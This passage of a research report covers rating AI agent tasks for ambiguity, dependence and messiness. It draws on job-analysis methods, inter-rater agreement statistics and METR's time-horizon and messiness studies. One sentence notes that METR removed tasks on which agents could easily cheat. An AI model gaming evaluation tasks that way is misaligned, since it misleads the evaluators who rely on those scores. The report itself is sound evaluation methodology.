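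Dependence on other people can make a technically easy task hard. Barres and colleagues describe an employee who must determine the official start dates of a group of workers after a merger. The calculation may be trivial, but the facts may be spread across a handbook, the merger agreement, a consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some sources may conflict, and some may be confidential. The researchers use "organizational difficulty" for the difficulty that comes from depending on other people, their information and their authority. Technical difficulty is the difficulty that remains when the goal, the inputs and the authority to act are given. Solving a hard engineering problem from a complete specification is technically difficult but organizationally easy, while designing a clinical trial for a new drug is difficult in both ways. Barres and colleagues count Thompson's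 forms as part of organizational difficulty and add information, authority, timing, incentives and changing conditions.

### Rating one task for an AI agent

Almost all the questionnaires above were written for employees who know their jobs from months or years of experience. An AI agent usually receives one task at a time, and the person rating that task may never have done the job. Anyone using the questions for agent tasks therefore has to reword them to cover a single task instead of a whole job, and give them to people rating the task instead of employees describing their own work.

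McShane's *Does your job require an organic or mechanistic structure?* shows how to make part of this change. In items adapted from Withey, Daft and Cooper, among others, people rate whether their job "has a well-defined sequence of steps to complete most tasks". This statement describes the job directly, and an observer could rate it if "most tasks" were replaced with "this task". Other items need more changes, as this table of possible rewordings shows.

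| What workers rate | Could an observer rate it for one task? | Possible question about an agent's task |
|---|---|---|
| A known way to do the work | Yes, with expertise in the field | Is there a known method for this task? |
| An understandable sequence of steps | Yes | Could a competent person list the steps before starting? |
| Procedures they can rely on | Yes, after trying the procedures | Do the available procedures work in this case? |
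| Duties that stay the same from day to day | No, because this concerns many tasks | How many unexpected events occur during the task? |
| When to do each part of the job | Only if the task has several parts or deadlines | Can the agent find out what to do first and by when? |
| The standards others will apply | Yes, if the observer can see the scoring rules | Can the agent find out every requirement that affects its score? |
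| Conflicting demands from superiors | Yes, if the materials include the demands | Do any instructions make it impossible to follow others? |
| Their own certainty about what others expect | No | Do informed readers agree on what the request means? |

The analyzability items transfer most easily, but the rater has to specify whose knowledge to assume. For example, an issue in METR's software could be analyzable for a maintainer but not for an outside contractor. For an AI agent, it makes sense to compare what the agent can find in its environment with what a worker could find on the job.

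Variety doesn't apply well to a single task. A rater can count the unexpected events in one task, but needs a whole set of tasks to judge whether the work is the same from day to day. Evaluators could measure this sameness in a benchmark by checking how many of its tasks the same procedure would solve.

Questions about a worker's own certainty are the least suited to agent tasks. Under one definition that Bauer and Simmon cite, a role is ambiguous only if the person in it is aware of being uncertain. But a request for "the sales figures" can be ambiguous even if an agent chooses one interpretation without noticing the others. Asking the agent how certain it is would measure the agent rather than the task, and the answer could change with the next model.

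It may be better to ask the people who make such requests. Kahn and colleagues interviewed them for a 1964 study of stress in organizations, but Bauer and Simmon note that most later researchers asked only the workers. An evaluator could show a request to several people who might have sent it and ask each one separately what they would accept. If each gives a different but definite answer, the request is ambiguous even if they all find it clear.

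Such a rating would show how ambiguous a task is, but not whether the ambiguity is realistic. For instance, the incomplete prompts in SWE-Bench Pro were highly ambiguous about performance criteria, and the agent had nobody to ask, whereas a developer would. A rater therefore has to record whether anyone can resolve the ambiguity, and how, in both the test and the target work.

Dependence needs a similar comparison. An observer can often identify Thompson's forms of dependence from a description of who provides what to whom, without asking workers how they feel about it. If a designer puts all three regional files in the agent's folder, the sequential dependence on colleagues disappears, though the calculations stay the same. Simulated colleagues restore some of it, but Barres et al. consider it an open question whether language models are valid substitutes for people in this role.

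The existing evidence of validity transfers even less well than the questions. Researchers have tested measures of role ambiguity largely against outcomes such as job satisfaction, tension and the intention to leave. Bauer and Simmon describe a 1998 study of salespeople by Singh, who concluded that reducing ambiguity beyond a certain point could increase tension and make people more likely to want to leave. These findings don't show whether an agent will do a task well. A high alpha also doesn't show that two observers would give the same task the same rating, because alpha measures only how consistent each person's answers are with one another.

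## How far do people agree when they rate jobs and tasks?

If one rater finds a request for "the sales figures" ambiguous and another finds it clear, the rating depends on the rater as well as the task. Organizational psychologists have long studied such differences because employers use job analysis, the systematic description of what a job involves, to set pay and design hiring tests and training. Most of their evidence is about whole jobs, but the same statistics apply to single tasks.

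Raters can rank tasks consistently without giving them the same scores. If one rater always scores tasks a point higher than another, inter-rater reliability is perfect because both put the tasks in the same order, but inter-rater agreement is poor because they never give a task the same score. Reliability is enough to tell which of two tasks is more ambiguous, but an evaluator who sets a cutoff, such as a realism rating of at least 4 out of 5, also needs agreement.

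### Five statistics

| Statistic | What it answers |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | How often do raters give the same answer? |
| Cohen's kappa | How far do two raters agree beyond chance? |
| Krippendorff's alpha | How far do any number of raters agree beyond chance, even if some ratings are missing? |
| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | How much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between tasks? |
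| Within-group index (r_wg) | How closely do raters agree about a single task? |

Percent agreement is the easiest measure to understand, but it can be very misleading. Suppose two raters check 100 tasks for a rare feature, such as irreversible mistakes. Each finds it in 5 tasks, but only 1 task is on both lists. Their percent agreement is still 92%, because neither rater found the feature in 91 of the tasks.

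| | Rater B: present | Rater B: absent |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: present | 1 | 4 |
| Rater A: absent | 4 | 91 |

The raters agree on 92% of the tasks, but nearly all of this agreement is about tasks in which neither found the feature. If each had picked 5 tasks at random, they would have agreed on 90.5% on average, because 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with this chance agreement, pₑ:

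κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16

Kappa is 1 if raters agree completely and 0 if they agree no more than chance would predict. At 0.16, these raters agreed only slightly more than chance would predict on whether the feature was present.

Kappa also depends on how common the feature is. If each rater had found it in 50 tasks and they had still disagreed about 8, kappa would have been 0.84, so it helps to publish the four counts along with kappa. Abedi, Baker and Herl, who compared several statistics on simulated and real data, note that percent agreement is less stable than other measures and more sensitive to the number of raters and the distribution of their ratings.

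Krippendorff's alpha, which is a different statistic from Cronbach's alpha, starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. In the example, the raters disagree on 8% of the tasks. If all 200 of their ratings were paired at random, about 9.5% of the pairs would disagree, so alpha is also about 0.16. Alpha is useful when there are more than two raters or some have skipped tasks. On a scale from 1 to 5, it can also treat ratings of 1 and 5 as a larger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5.

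The intraclass correlation suits numerical scales. In its simplest form, it is the variance between tasks divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. The consistency version ignores differences in how strict raters are overall, while the absolute agreement version counts them as error. If one rater gives four tasks 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the consistency version is 1, the absolute agreement version is 0.77, and percent agreement is zero.

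The within-group index can be calculated for a single task:

r_wg = 1 − s² / σ²

Here s² is the variance of the ratings the task received, and σ² is the variance if raters chose every point on the scale equally often. On a five-point scale, σ² is 2. If five raters give a task 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5, s² is 0.5 and r_wg is 0.75. A high r_wg doesn't show that raters can tell tasks apart, since raters who all gave every task a 4 would have an r_wg of 1 for every task.

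Raters can easily agree more than they would by answering at random, because people tend to favor some parts of a scale whatever they are rating. Even so, *Interrater Agreement of Incumbent Job Specification Importance Ratings* found that agreement, measured with r_wg, was nearly always below acceptable levels. In that study, 38,041 workers in 61 US federal occupations rated how important various requirements were for their own jobs.

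### More raters and different kinds of error

Averaging several people's ratings cancels out some of their individual errors. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much this helps:

R = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

Here r is the reliability of one rater and R is the reliability of the average of k raters. If one rater has a reliability of 0.50, the average of three has a reliability of 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. It would take four raters to reach 0.80 and nine to reach 0.90. The formula has the same form as the one for Cronbach's alpha, with raters in place of questionnaire items.

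The prediction assumes that raters are interchangeable and make independent errors. If they all misunderstand a job in the same way, adding more raters will not remove the misunderstanding from their average. Averaging more ratings makes the mean more stable, but individual raters will disagree as much as before.

Researchers can use generalizability theory to find where rating errors come from, which a single reliability figure doesn't show. They have raters judge tasks under several conditions, then estimate how much each condition contributes to the variation. Suppose three people rate 20 tasks for ambiguity, then rate them again a month later. Some of the variation will come from real differences between the tasks. The rest could arise because one rater is stricter, everyone is stricter the second time, or a rater who is an accountant finds the sales report task clearer than the others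 do.

These errors have different remedies. If raters react differently to particular tasks, adding raters will help. If the same people change their minds from month to month, the evaluator could average their ratings over several occasions. Differences in overall strictness hardly matter when the same people rate all the tasks being ranked, but they matter a lot when different people rate each benchmark. *Effects of descriptor specificity and observability on incumbent work analysis ratings* divided the variance in this way for importance ratings from 47,137 workers in more than 300 occupations. The items ranged from tasks, which an observer can see, to traits, which an observer has to infer. Other research found that ratings of skills and traits are usually reliable, but less so than ratings of tasks.

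### Who rates jobs most consistently

*A Meta-Analysis of Job Analysis Reliability* (Dierdorff and Wilson, 2003) combined 299 reliability estimates from 46 studies. Average inter-rater reliability was 0.77 for specific tasks, such as "cleans teeth using a water-pick", and 0.61 for general activities, such as "estimating quantity". Reliability varied widely between studies. For tasks, the paper estimated that most true values lie between 0.45 and 1.

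The averages also combine panels of very different sizes. Workers who rated tasks in their own jobs had an average reliability of 0.77, compared with 0.63 for professional job analysts. But the studies of workers had about 240 participants per estimate, and the studies of analysts about 16. The order reversed when Dierdorff and Wilson used the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate the reliability of equal numbers of raters. For a questionnaire with 100 items, they obtained these values:

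| Who rated the tasks | 5 raters | 15 raters | 25 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in the job | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Supervisors and other technical experts | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Professional job analysts | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

By these estimates, five analysts are more reliable than 25 workers. The evidence about analysts is thin, with only 10 estimates compared with 100 for workers. Workers may also disagree because people with the same job title do different things, in which case some of the apparent error is real variation in the work. This applies less to raters of an agent's task, who can all read the same instructions and files, though they may still have different versions of the target work in mind.

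The advantage of specific items was less robust. With five raters and 100 items, reliability was 0.31 for tasks and 0.38 for general activities. Task ratings were more reliable only with larger panels or longer questionnaires. Breaking a question into specific items may therefore not make ratings more reliable when evaluators have only a few raters.

Reliability also depends on what raters judge. With five raters and 100 items, reliability was 0.43 for ratings of a task's importance and 0.37 for its difficulty, but 0.29 for how often people did the task and 0.23 for how much time they spent on it. One might have expected the opposite, because frequency and time are matters of fact.

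Raters don't fully agree with themselves either. When people rated the same job again after an average of 6.5 weeks, their two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.69. An evaluator who collects only one set of ratings from each person can't tell how much of the disagreement between raters comes from this inconsistency.

### Eight analysts and 52 abilities

The US Department of Labor's Occupational Information Network, or O*NET, describes over 900 occupations. Workers provide information about their tasks, but trained analysts rate the abilities each occupation requires. The analysts probably understand the definitions of the abilities better than workers do, and some workers may exaggerate in the hope of influencing pay or training.

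Burgoyne and Reeder (2025), in _O*NET Analyst Ratings of Occupational Abilities_, examined a round of ratings for 78 occupations. Eight analysts read information about each occupation and rated the importance and required level of 52 abilities. Burgoyne and Reeder calculated an intraclass correlation (ICC) for each occupation to test whether the analysts ordered its abilities in the same way. The median ICC was 0.98, and only "Fishing and Hunting Workers" fell below the target of 0.80.

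This agreement is easier to reach because the abilities are so different from each other. Anyone can see that a historian needs written comprehension more than peripheral vision, but it is harder to say whether a historian needs more written comprehension than a tax preparer does. Burgoyne and Reeder therefore also calculated how consistently analysts ordered occupations on each ability, using 965 sets of ratings from the past ten rounds. The median reliability for eight analysts was still high, at 0.93 for importance and 0.95 for level.

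A reliability of 0.93 for eight analysts implies about 0.62 for one. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* found a somewhat lower average, 0.52, for supervisors' ratings of overall job performance. But the single-analyst reliability of importance ratings varied by ability, from 0.83 for static strength to 0.17 for selective attention (the ability to concentrate without being distracted), with putting information in order at 0.38. Reaching a reliability of 0.80 for selective attention would take 20 analysts.

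The figures for selective attention also show why low reliability need not mean that raters disagree much. The standard error of measurement, the typical error in an average rating, is

SE = SD × √(1 − R)

where SD is the standard deviation of the average ratings across occupations. On the importance scale, which runs from 1 to 5, the error was 0.13 for selective attention and 0.14 for arm-hand steadiness. Yet the eight-analyst reliability was 0.62 for selective attention and 0.98 for arm-hand steadiness. Solving the equation for SD shows why. Occupations differed by only about 0.2 points in their need for selective attention, but by about 1 point in their need for a steady hand. In the same way, raters of a benchmark whose tasks are all about equally realistic could agree closely and still have a low reliability.

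When O*NET analysts rated an occupation that had been rated in an earlier round, they could see the previous average ratings, so they were not fully independent of the earlier raters. Burgoyne and Reeder suggest that agreement may have been slightly lower than in some earlier rounds because 20 of the 78 occupations were new and had no previous averages. Part of the usual agreement may therefore come from analysts starting from the same averages. An evaluator who shows raters existing scores for a task would face the same problem.

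### Anchored levels in the US civil service

A scale is easier to use consistently if every number has a description, or anchor. The US government uses anchored levels to set grades for federal jobs. Its Factor Evaluation System, described in OPM's *Introduction to the Position Classification Standards* (2009), from the Office of Personnel Management, awards points to a position on nine factors and converts the total into a pay grade. Two of the factors, guidelines and complexity, closely match the subjects of research on task ambiguity and complexity. The levels, in shortened form, are:

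| Level | Guidelines for the work | Points | Complexity of the work | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detailed and complete | 25 | Clear-cut tasks, little or no choice | 25 |
| 2 | Established procedures to select from | 125 | A few easily recognized situations | 75 |
| 3 | Some gaps, or only partly applicable | 275 | Many possible courses of action | 150 |
| 4 | Scarce, or stated in general terms | 450 | Unusual circumstances, incomplete or conflicting data | 225 |
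| 5 | Broad policies that need extensive interpretation | 650 | Major uncertainty about the approach | 325 |
| 6 | – | – | Largely undefined issues | 450 |

The steps are unequal, with a move from level 1 to level 2 on guidelines adding 100 points and a move from level 4 to level 5 adding 200. The system also distinguishes guidelines from knowledge. A medical technologist may know four standard tests for a diagnosis, but a laboratory's policy may allow only one of them. This distinction would be useful for rating agents' tasks, because a model's training may cover how people usually do the work but not how a particular employer wants it done.

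According to OPM's *Digest of Significant Classification Decisions and Opinions* (1992), a position must meet the full intent of a level to receive credit for it. OPM's *Competency-Based Classification Process Guidance* similarly tells classifiers to assign the level that the evidence fully supports. Such a rule gives raters a common answer when a job falls between two levels.

However, the full-intent rule works badly for levels that combine several features. Suppose finance and sales define "sales" differently, so the employee writing the monthly sales report has conflicting data. The complexity factor first mentions conflicting data at level 4, but that level also requires varied duties with many unrelated processes. Under the rule, the report would receive a lower level, and the conflicting data, its most troublesome feature, would not affect the score. The factor was designed for whole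 positions, which usually include many tasks. A scale for single tasks would need to rate conflicting data and the variety of processes separately.

### Ratings of single tasks

Wong and Campion's *Development and Test of a Task Level Model of Motivational Job Design* (1991) came closer to what an evaluator of agent tasks would need. They studied 67 jobs at a US university, each with about six tasks, and trained six doctoral students to rate the tasks from written descriptions. Two students rated each job on each of three measures: how motivating its tasks were, how much they depended on each other, and how similar they were.

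To rate dependence, the students compared every pair of tasks within a job, so a job with six tasks had 15 pairs. They answered 14 questions about each pair, such as whether one task obtains information for the other. For example, the pair of taking an X-ray and checking the quality of the film scored high, while the pair of scheduling X-rays and cleaning the room scored low.

| Measure | Consistency between items (Cronbach's alpha) | Reliability of two raters' average | Implied reliability of one rater |
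|---|---|---|---|
| Motivating features | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Dependence between tasks | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Similarity between tasks | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.41 |

The last column comes from applying the Spearman-Brown formula in reverse. The measures with the highest Cronbach's alphas had the lowest inter-rater reliability. Each student answered the questions about dependence consistently, but the two often disagreed about which jobs had the most dependent tasks.

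The 0.91 may overstate how consistent the raters were. Wong and Campion added up the scores for all the tasks in a job, so jobs with more tasks tended to score higher. If the 0.91 describes these totals, it partly reflects the number of tasks, which was the same for both raters. Wong and Campion also adjusted each student's scores to remove differences in strictness, so the figures measure reliability rather than agreement.

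The students trained until they reached 90% agreement, and each spent about 25 hours rating, but their reliability on the actual tasks was still not high. Dependence between tasks also matters for realism, and these results suggest that two trained raters may not be enough to measure it well.

### Agreement without accuracy

People can agree because they share a stereotype. In 1979, Smith and Hakel compared ratings of 25 jobs by experts and by people who knew little about them, and found little difference. *Social and Cognitive Sources of Potential Inaccuracy in Job Analysis* (Morgeson and Campion, 1997) reports that a 1982 study by Jones and colleagues also got acceptable agreement from raters who had read only job descriptions. One interpretation was that raters don't need detailed knowledge of a job. A more worrying one was that the experts' ratings also reflected common ideas about the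 jobs.

In 1984, Cornelius, DeNisi and Blencoe criticized Smith and Hakel for using averaged ratings and for including items that raters had marked "does not apply" in their reliability calculations. Such items can greatly inflate a correlation. Suppose two people rate a job on 100 items. Both give 0 to the 50 items that obviously don't apply, such as operating a crane in an office job. On the other 50, their ratings are evenly spread from 1 to 5 and unrelated. Across all 100 items, the correlation is still about 0.69. A checklist such as METR's messiness factors could inflate correlations between raters in the same way if some factors were obviously absent from most tasks.

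In their own study of nine jobs, Cornelius and colleagues found an average reliability of 0.54 for inexperienced raters and 0.65 for experts. The average correlation between the two groups' ratings was only 0.41. Raters who knew a job better also tended to give ratings that were more reliable and closer to the experts'. DeNisi, Cornelius and Blencoe confirmed the findings in 1987.

Friedman and Harvey found a larger gap in 1986. Experts had an average reliability of 0.90, while inexperienced raters reached at most 0.45, and giving them more written information did not make their ratings more accurate. Harvey and Lozada-Larsen measured accuracy in more detail in 1988. They found that information helped inexperienced raters predict how jobs differed on particular items, but not enough for them to replace workers as raters. A 1991 thesis, *Behavioral specificity and reliability in job analysis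 and job specification*, also found that raters without knowledge of a job could not match experts' reliability.

Most of this evidence contradicts Smith and Hakel, but the inexperienced raters were typically students who had never done the job, and people with some related experience might do better. For agent evaluations, the results are a reason to recruit raters who have done the target work and to compare their ratings with those of people who have only read the task.

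Experts can also agree on a wrong rating. Morgeson and Campion list 16 possible sources of inaccuracy in job ratings, in four groups. The examples in the table apply them to ratings of agents' tasks.

| Group | Sources of inaccuracy | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Social influence | Conformity, shifts to extreme views in groups, loss of motivation | Raters adopt a senior colleague's view of a task |
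| Self-presentation | Impression management, social desirability, meeting the researcher's expectations | Designers rate their own tasks as realistic |
| Limited capacity | Information overload, mental shortcuts, categorization | A rater treats every coding task as routine |
| Biased processing | Carelessness, irrelevant information, inadequate information, order and contrast, halo, leniency or severity, effects of the method | A task seems clearer because the previous one was very confusing |

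Some of these biases reduce agreement and others increase it. Pressure to conform can make a panel's ratings nearly identical without making them more accurate, so collecting ratings separately before any discussion is safer. Halo, in which a rater's general impression of a task influences every rating they give it, can make a questionnaire look consistent.

Morgeson and Campion drew most of their list from research on other kinds of judgment and did not try to estimate the size of each effect, but they cite some direct evidence about jobs. In a 1986 study, Green and Stutzman gave 290 workers a questionnaire with 115 tasks relevant to their jobs and five irrelevant ones. Only half of the workers consistently rejected the irrelevant tasks, and 57% reported spending time on tasks they could not have performed. Carelessness, difficult wording or a wish to make the job look complex could explain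 this. A questionnaire about agents' tasks could also list a few features that are certainly absent, which would be an easy way to check the raters.

Irrelevant information can also affect ratings. Grams and Schwab found that raters evaluated a bank representative's job more highly than an auditor's if they had read that the representative's job paid more, and less highly if they had read that it paid less. Raters who know that the best AI models fail a task might similarly overrate its complexity, so evaluators should hide model scores from them.

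Training can reduce some biases in job ratings. Aguinis, Mazurkiewicz and Heggestad (2009), in *Using Web-Based Frame-of-Reference Training to Decrease Biases*, tested training that gives raters a common standard. In a field experiment, it weakened the link between raters' own personalities and the personality traits they thought a job required. But raters could also learn the same mistaken standard from training, and they would then agree more while their ratings were still wrong.

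### Rating a job by its longest task

The psychologist Elliott Jaques hoped to avoid many of these subjective judgments by measuring responsibility in units of time. He developed the idea in the 1950s while studying pay at the Glacier Metal Company in London. He defined a job's "time span of discretion" as the longest time an employee has to use their own judgment on a task before a manager can tell whether the work is good enough. He later defined it by the target completion time of the longest task in the role.

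An employee whose longest assignment is the monthly sales report would have a time span of about a month. If the same employee also had two years to introduce a new accounting system, the time span would be two years, even if the project took up little of the working week. Jaques argued that people whose jobs have the same time span consider the same pay fair, even in different occupations.

Researchers disagreed about whether this was true. Roy Richardson's *Fair Pay and Work* (1971) supported Jaques by finding a strong correlation between time span and the pay that managers at Honeywell, a technology company, considered fair. Paul Goodman had tested the concept on managers in 1967 and found little support for it. Even a strong correlation would be ambiguous evidence, because senior managers usually have both longer assignments and higher pay expectations, so time span might measure rank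 more than the demands of the work.

The measure also depends on judgment, even though it is expressed as a length of time. An analyst has to decide where one task ends and another begins, and a manager has to say when poor work would become apparent. The longest task may not be the hardest. An employee could spend two years converting old files by a fixed procedure, while a surgeon makes much more demanding decisions within minutes.

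Time span differs from METR's time horizon, which is based on the time people spend working on a task. Choosing a supplier for a two-year contract might take a week of work, but the manager may not know for many months whether the choice was good. A test that ends when the agent picks a supplier could closely match the week of work but still leave out the delay before the result is known.

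## How have AI evaluators rated the messiness and realism of their tasks?

AI evaluators have only recently begun to rate their tasks the way job analysts rate jobs. Kwa and colleagues made the most detailed attempt in METR's 2025 paper on time horizons. METR's researchers had noticed that agents struggled when a task gave no clear feedback or when the agents had to look for information without being told to. So they listed 16 features that they expected to be more common in real work than in their tests, and checked whether agents failed more often on tasks with those features.

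### Separating messiness from length

Agents also fail more often on longer tasks, so the researchers first had to predict how often an agent should succeed on a task of a given length. They used the formula that defines the time horizon:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human completion time, h is the agent's time horizon, and β reflects how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. If t equals h, the formula gives σ(0) = 0.5, so h is the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR estimates t from the times of people who completed the task, then finds the values of h and β that best fit the agent's results.

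Suppose an agent has a time horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6, using logarithms to base 2. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the agent's chance of success is p = σ(0.6 × −2) ≈ 0.23. It would have an 80% chance on a task of about 12 minutes, a fifth of its one-hour horizon. This gap is typical, since the 80% time horizons in the paper were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

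The messiness analysis uses the excess success rate, which is the actual success rate minus the predicted one. If the agent completes the four-hour task in one of eight attempts, its success rate is 12.5% and its excess success rate is about −11 percentage points. In a separate analysis of how similar the models are, Kwa and colleagues also divide the difference by the predicted rate, which would give −0.46. The two versions can rank tasks differently, because a shortfall of 10 points is a ninth of a predicted 90% but half of a predicted 20%.

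### Sixteen yes-or-no questions

A task's messiness score is the number of factors present, from 0 to 16. The factors fall into six rough groups:

| Group | A task gets one point for each of these |
|---|---|
| Origin | It represents or comes from real work, and nobody has deliberately simplified it |
| Costly mistakes | It depends on a limited resource; the agent can't easily return to the starting state; an early mistake could permanently lower the score |
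| Changing surroundings | The environment changes by itself; it is hard to tell what caused an effect; an opponent exploits weak play; the agent has to coordinate several things in real time |
| Unclear success | Scoring is not fully automatic; work can meet the stated criteria but miss the purpose; important details of the scoring are hidden; the agent has no ready way to check its answer |
| Missing knowledge | The agent has to gather information; something unusual makes the task much harder |
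| Self-change | The agent has to modify itself or its tools; it has to improve its own general abilities |

Some of these questions require a lot of judgment. To decide whether an irreversible mistake is likely, the rater imagines a professional who is weaker than 80% of their peers and new to the task. The factor is present if this person has more than a 20% chance of permanently limiting their score during the first half of the work.

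Other definitions are open to interpretation. For example, a task requires information seeking if the agent has to gather information that it "would not be expected to know ahead of time". Read literally, this covers any task with a data file, but the paper's example is probing how an unfamiliar system behaves, which suggests a narrower meaning.

One rater could give the three-file sales report a 3 and another a 7. It clearly has three of the factors, because it is real work, a person judges the result, and the employee has no easy way to check it. Four others are debatable. Requests to colleagues might count as information seeking or real-time coordination, late replies might count as a changing environment, and the director's unstated preference for exact or punctual figures might count as hidden scoring.

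Two contractors and one researcher at METR labeled the tasks. Kwa and colleagues don't report how many people rated each task or how often the raters agreed, so the reliability of the messiness score is unknown.

### How messiness affected success

METR rated the messiness of about 100 of its longer tasks. Most came from HCAST, a set of software tasks, and seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour problems in machine learning research. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the details.

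On the HCAST tasks, each additional messiness factor was associated with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower, relative to the rate predicted from task length. A task with a messiness score of 6 would therefore have a success rate about 24 points lower than an equally long task with a score of 3. Messiness accounted for a quarter of the variation in the difference between actual and predicted success rates (R² = 0.25).

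Random errors in the labels would make the measured effect smaller than the real one. With a reliability of 0.6, for example, a real effect of 13.5 points would appear as 8.1. But the measured effect could also be exaggerated if the raters knew which tasks agents had failed, and Kwa and colleagues don't mention hiding the results from them.

The estimate can't be extended to real work. It would put an agent's success rate at writing a research paper 47 to 96 percentage points below its rate on an average task of the same length, and the result would often be below zero. Kwa and colleagues call the straight line a rough approximation, and none of their tasks scored above 8.

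Agents improved at similar rates on messier and cleaner tasks. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. The rate of improvement matters more for forecasting than the gap in success rates between the groups. A constant gap would delay the date when agents reach a given success rate on messy tasks, but slower improvement on those tasks would make the delay grow.

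*Against the METR graph*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, argues that METR emphasized the wrong result. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which the article treats as the more realistic half. But messier tasks also tended to be longer, so messiness was not the only reason for the low success rate. Even the messier half consisted of tasks that scored no more than 8 for messiness, so it did not represent real work well either. The 30% figure is also out of date. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the METR paper's main authors wrote that time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper came out.

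### A messier task that was easier for the AI

Comparing different tasks can't show that messiness causes failure, because the tasks differ in many other ways. METR also tried making one task messier. In the original version, the agent had to search through folders of research papers to answer a question about "the AR report". In the messier version, the folders had random numbers for names, the files had names such as "final" and "my_file", and the question no longer named the report.

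People took 53 minutes on the messier version, compared with 24 on the original, but OpenAI's o1 model succeeded more often on it (50% vs. 34%). The original version misnamed the "ARA report" as the "AR report", and when o1 searched for that name, it often found nothing and guessed. Without the misleading name, it searched more broadly.

The contrast is even larger after adjusting for length. METR estimated o1's time horizon at 39 minutes. Assuming a β of 0.6 again, the formula predicts a success rate of about 60% on the original task and 43% on the messier one. The excess success rate would rise from −26 to +7 percentage points.

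In this test, METR used one task and one model, with only about a hundred attempts in total. If half of them were on each version, the standard error of the difference would be about 10 points, so chance could explain some or all of the improvement. The two versions also differed in both file names and instructions, and the new instructions removed an obstacle. Even so, the test shows that making a task messier for people can make it easier for a model. None of the 16 factors covers whether files have sensible names, so both versions might have received the same messiness score.

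### What the messiness score leaves out

The researchers chose factors they expected to make real tasks harder and to affect how well AI performed. They acknowledge that they therefore chose the factors partly for being likely to trouble the models of the time, so the link between messiness and failure may look too strong. They also expect adjustments based on the messiness score to work less well for models released much earlier or later.

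Each of the 16 factors counts for one point, so a task gets as many points for requiring the agent to improve its own general abilities as for lacking an answer checker. Kwa and colleagues don't report separate effects for the factors, so it is unclear whether most of them or only a few contributed to the result.

But adjusting for length leaves out the effects of messiness that people and agents share. Messiness can slow people down, as the scrambled file names did, and the formula already predicts that agents will fail more often on tasks that take people longer. The excess success rate therefore shows only whether messiness hurts agents more than human completion times would suggest.

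Some of the conditions that most interested METR were also rare or absent in the tasks. None required cooperation with people or other agents, few involved a scarce resource, and few carried a penalty for a single mistake. The study therefore can't show how much these conditions matter.

The largest gap is the lack of messiness scores for real jobs. The researchers estimated the range of 9 to 15 for a research paper by rating an imagined task. Without scores for a sample of real work, an average of 3.2 out of 16 doesn't show how unrealistic METR's tasks were. Some real work may score 2, and a test task that scores 8 would be too messy to represent it. A designer could also raise a task's score by adding an opponent and a limit on guesses, without making the task resemble a real job.

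### METR's later changes

METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, increasing the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It also changed or removed some tasks, mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scorers were faulty, or agents could easily cheat on them. These changes should make the scores more trustworthy, but clarifying a description can also make a task less like real work, where requests are often unclear.

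In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had lowered the time horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%. It also warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to modeling choices because agents could now do most of the tasks. Excess success rates depend on the same fitted curve, so they are sensitive to these choices too.

By May, METR was warning on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts its measurements, that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. METR still describes its tasks there as "much cleaner" than real work and cites the 2025 messiness result as evidence that this matters. It also cites later research in which agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

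Automatic scoring may also make tests less realistic over time. According to the January note for METR, AI companies can train models on any kind of task that a program can grade. To keep such tasks from overestimating real performance, evaluators would have to make them more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, which is hard.

### GPT-5.4 as a rater

In 2026, a researcher using METR's data looked for features that could explain why newer models do much better on some tasks than on others of the same length. The researcher placed GPT-5.4 in each HCAST and RE-Bench task's environment, with the tools an agent would have, and asked it to grade the task on about 25 factors. Most were yes-or-no questions. Some factors were similar to METR's, such as whether the agent could recover from mistakes or check its own score. Others covered how familiar the work was, such as whether it resembled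 tasks that companies train models on.

The researcher then compared the grades with the excess success rates of two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex). Three factors, chosen in advance as the most promising, had only small effects, one of them in the opposite direction to the one expected. Only one factor in a wider set, whether the agent could complete the task by combining approaches it already knew, had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction. That effect was barely significant, and only on one of three measures.

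These results don't directly contradict METR's. The researcher tested factors mostly one at a time, while METR tested their sum, and many weak effects can add up to a moderate one. The models were also newer, and METR had expected its own factors to work less well for later models. The results were uncertain enough that the researcher could have missed useful effects.

The grades may have been poor. The researcher checked only some of them, found several definitions vague, and didn't always understand the tasks well enough to judge. Reference solutions might have helped GPT-5.4 see how much original thinking a task required, but it had none. Because GPT-5.4 was the only rater, there was also no way to estimate inter-rater reliability, so it is impossible to tell whether the factors didn't matter or GPT-5.4 graded them badly. Having several experts rate a sample of the same tasks would have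 helped to separate these explanations.

### Plausible changes that work as intended

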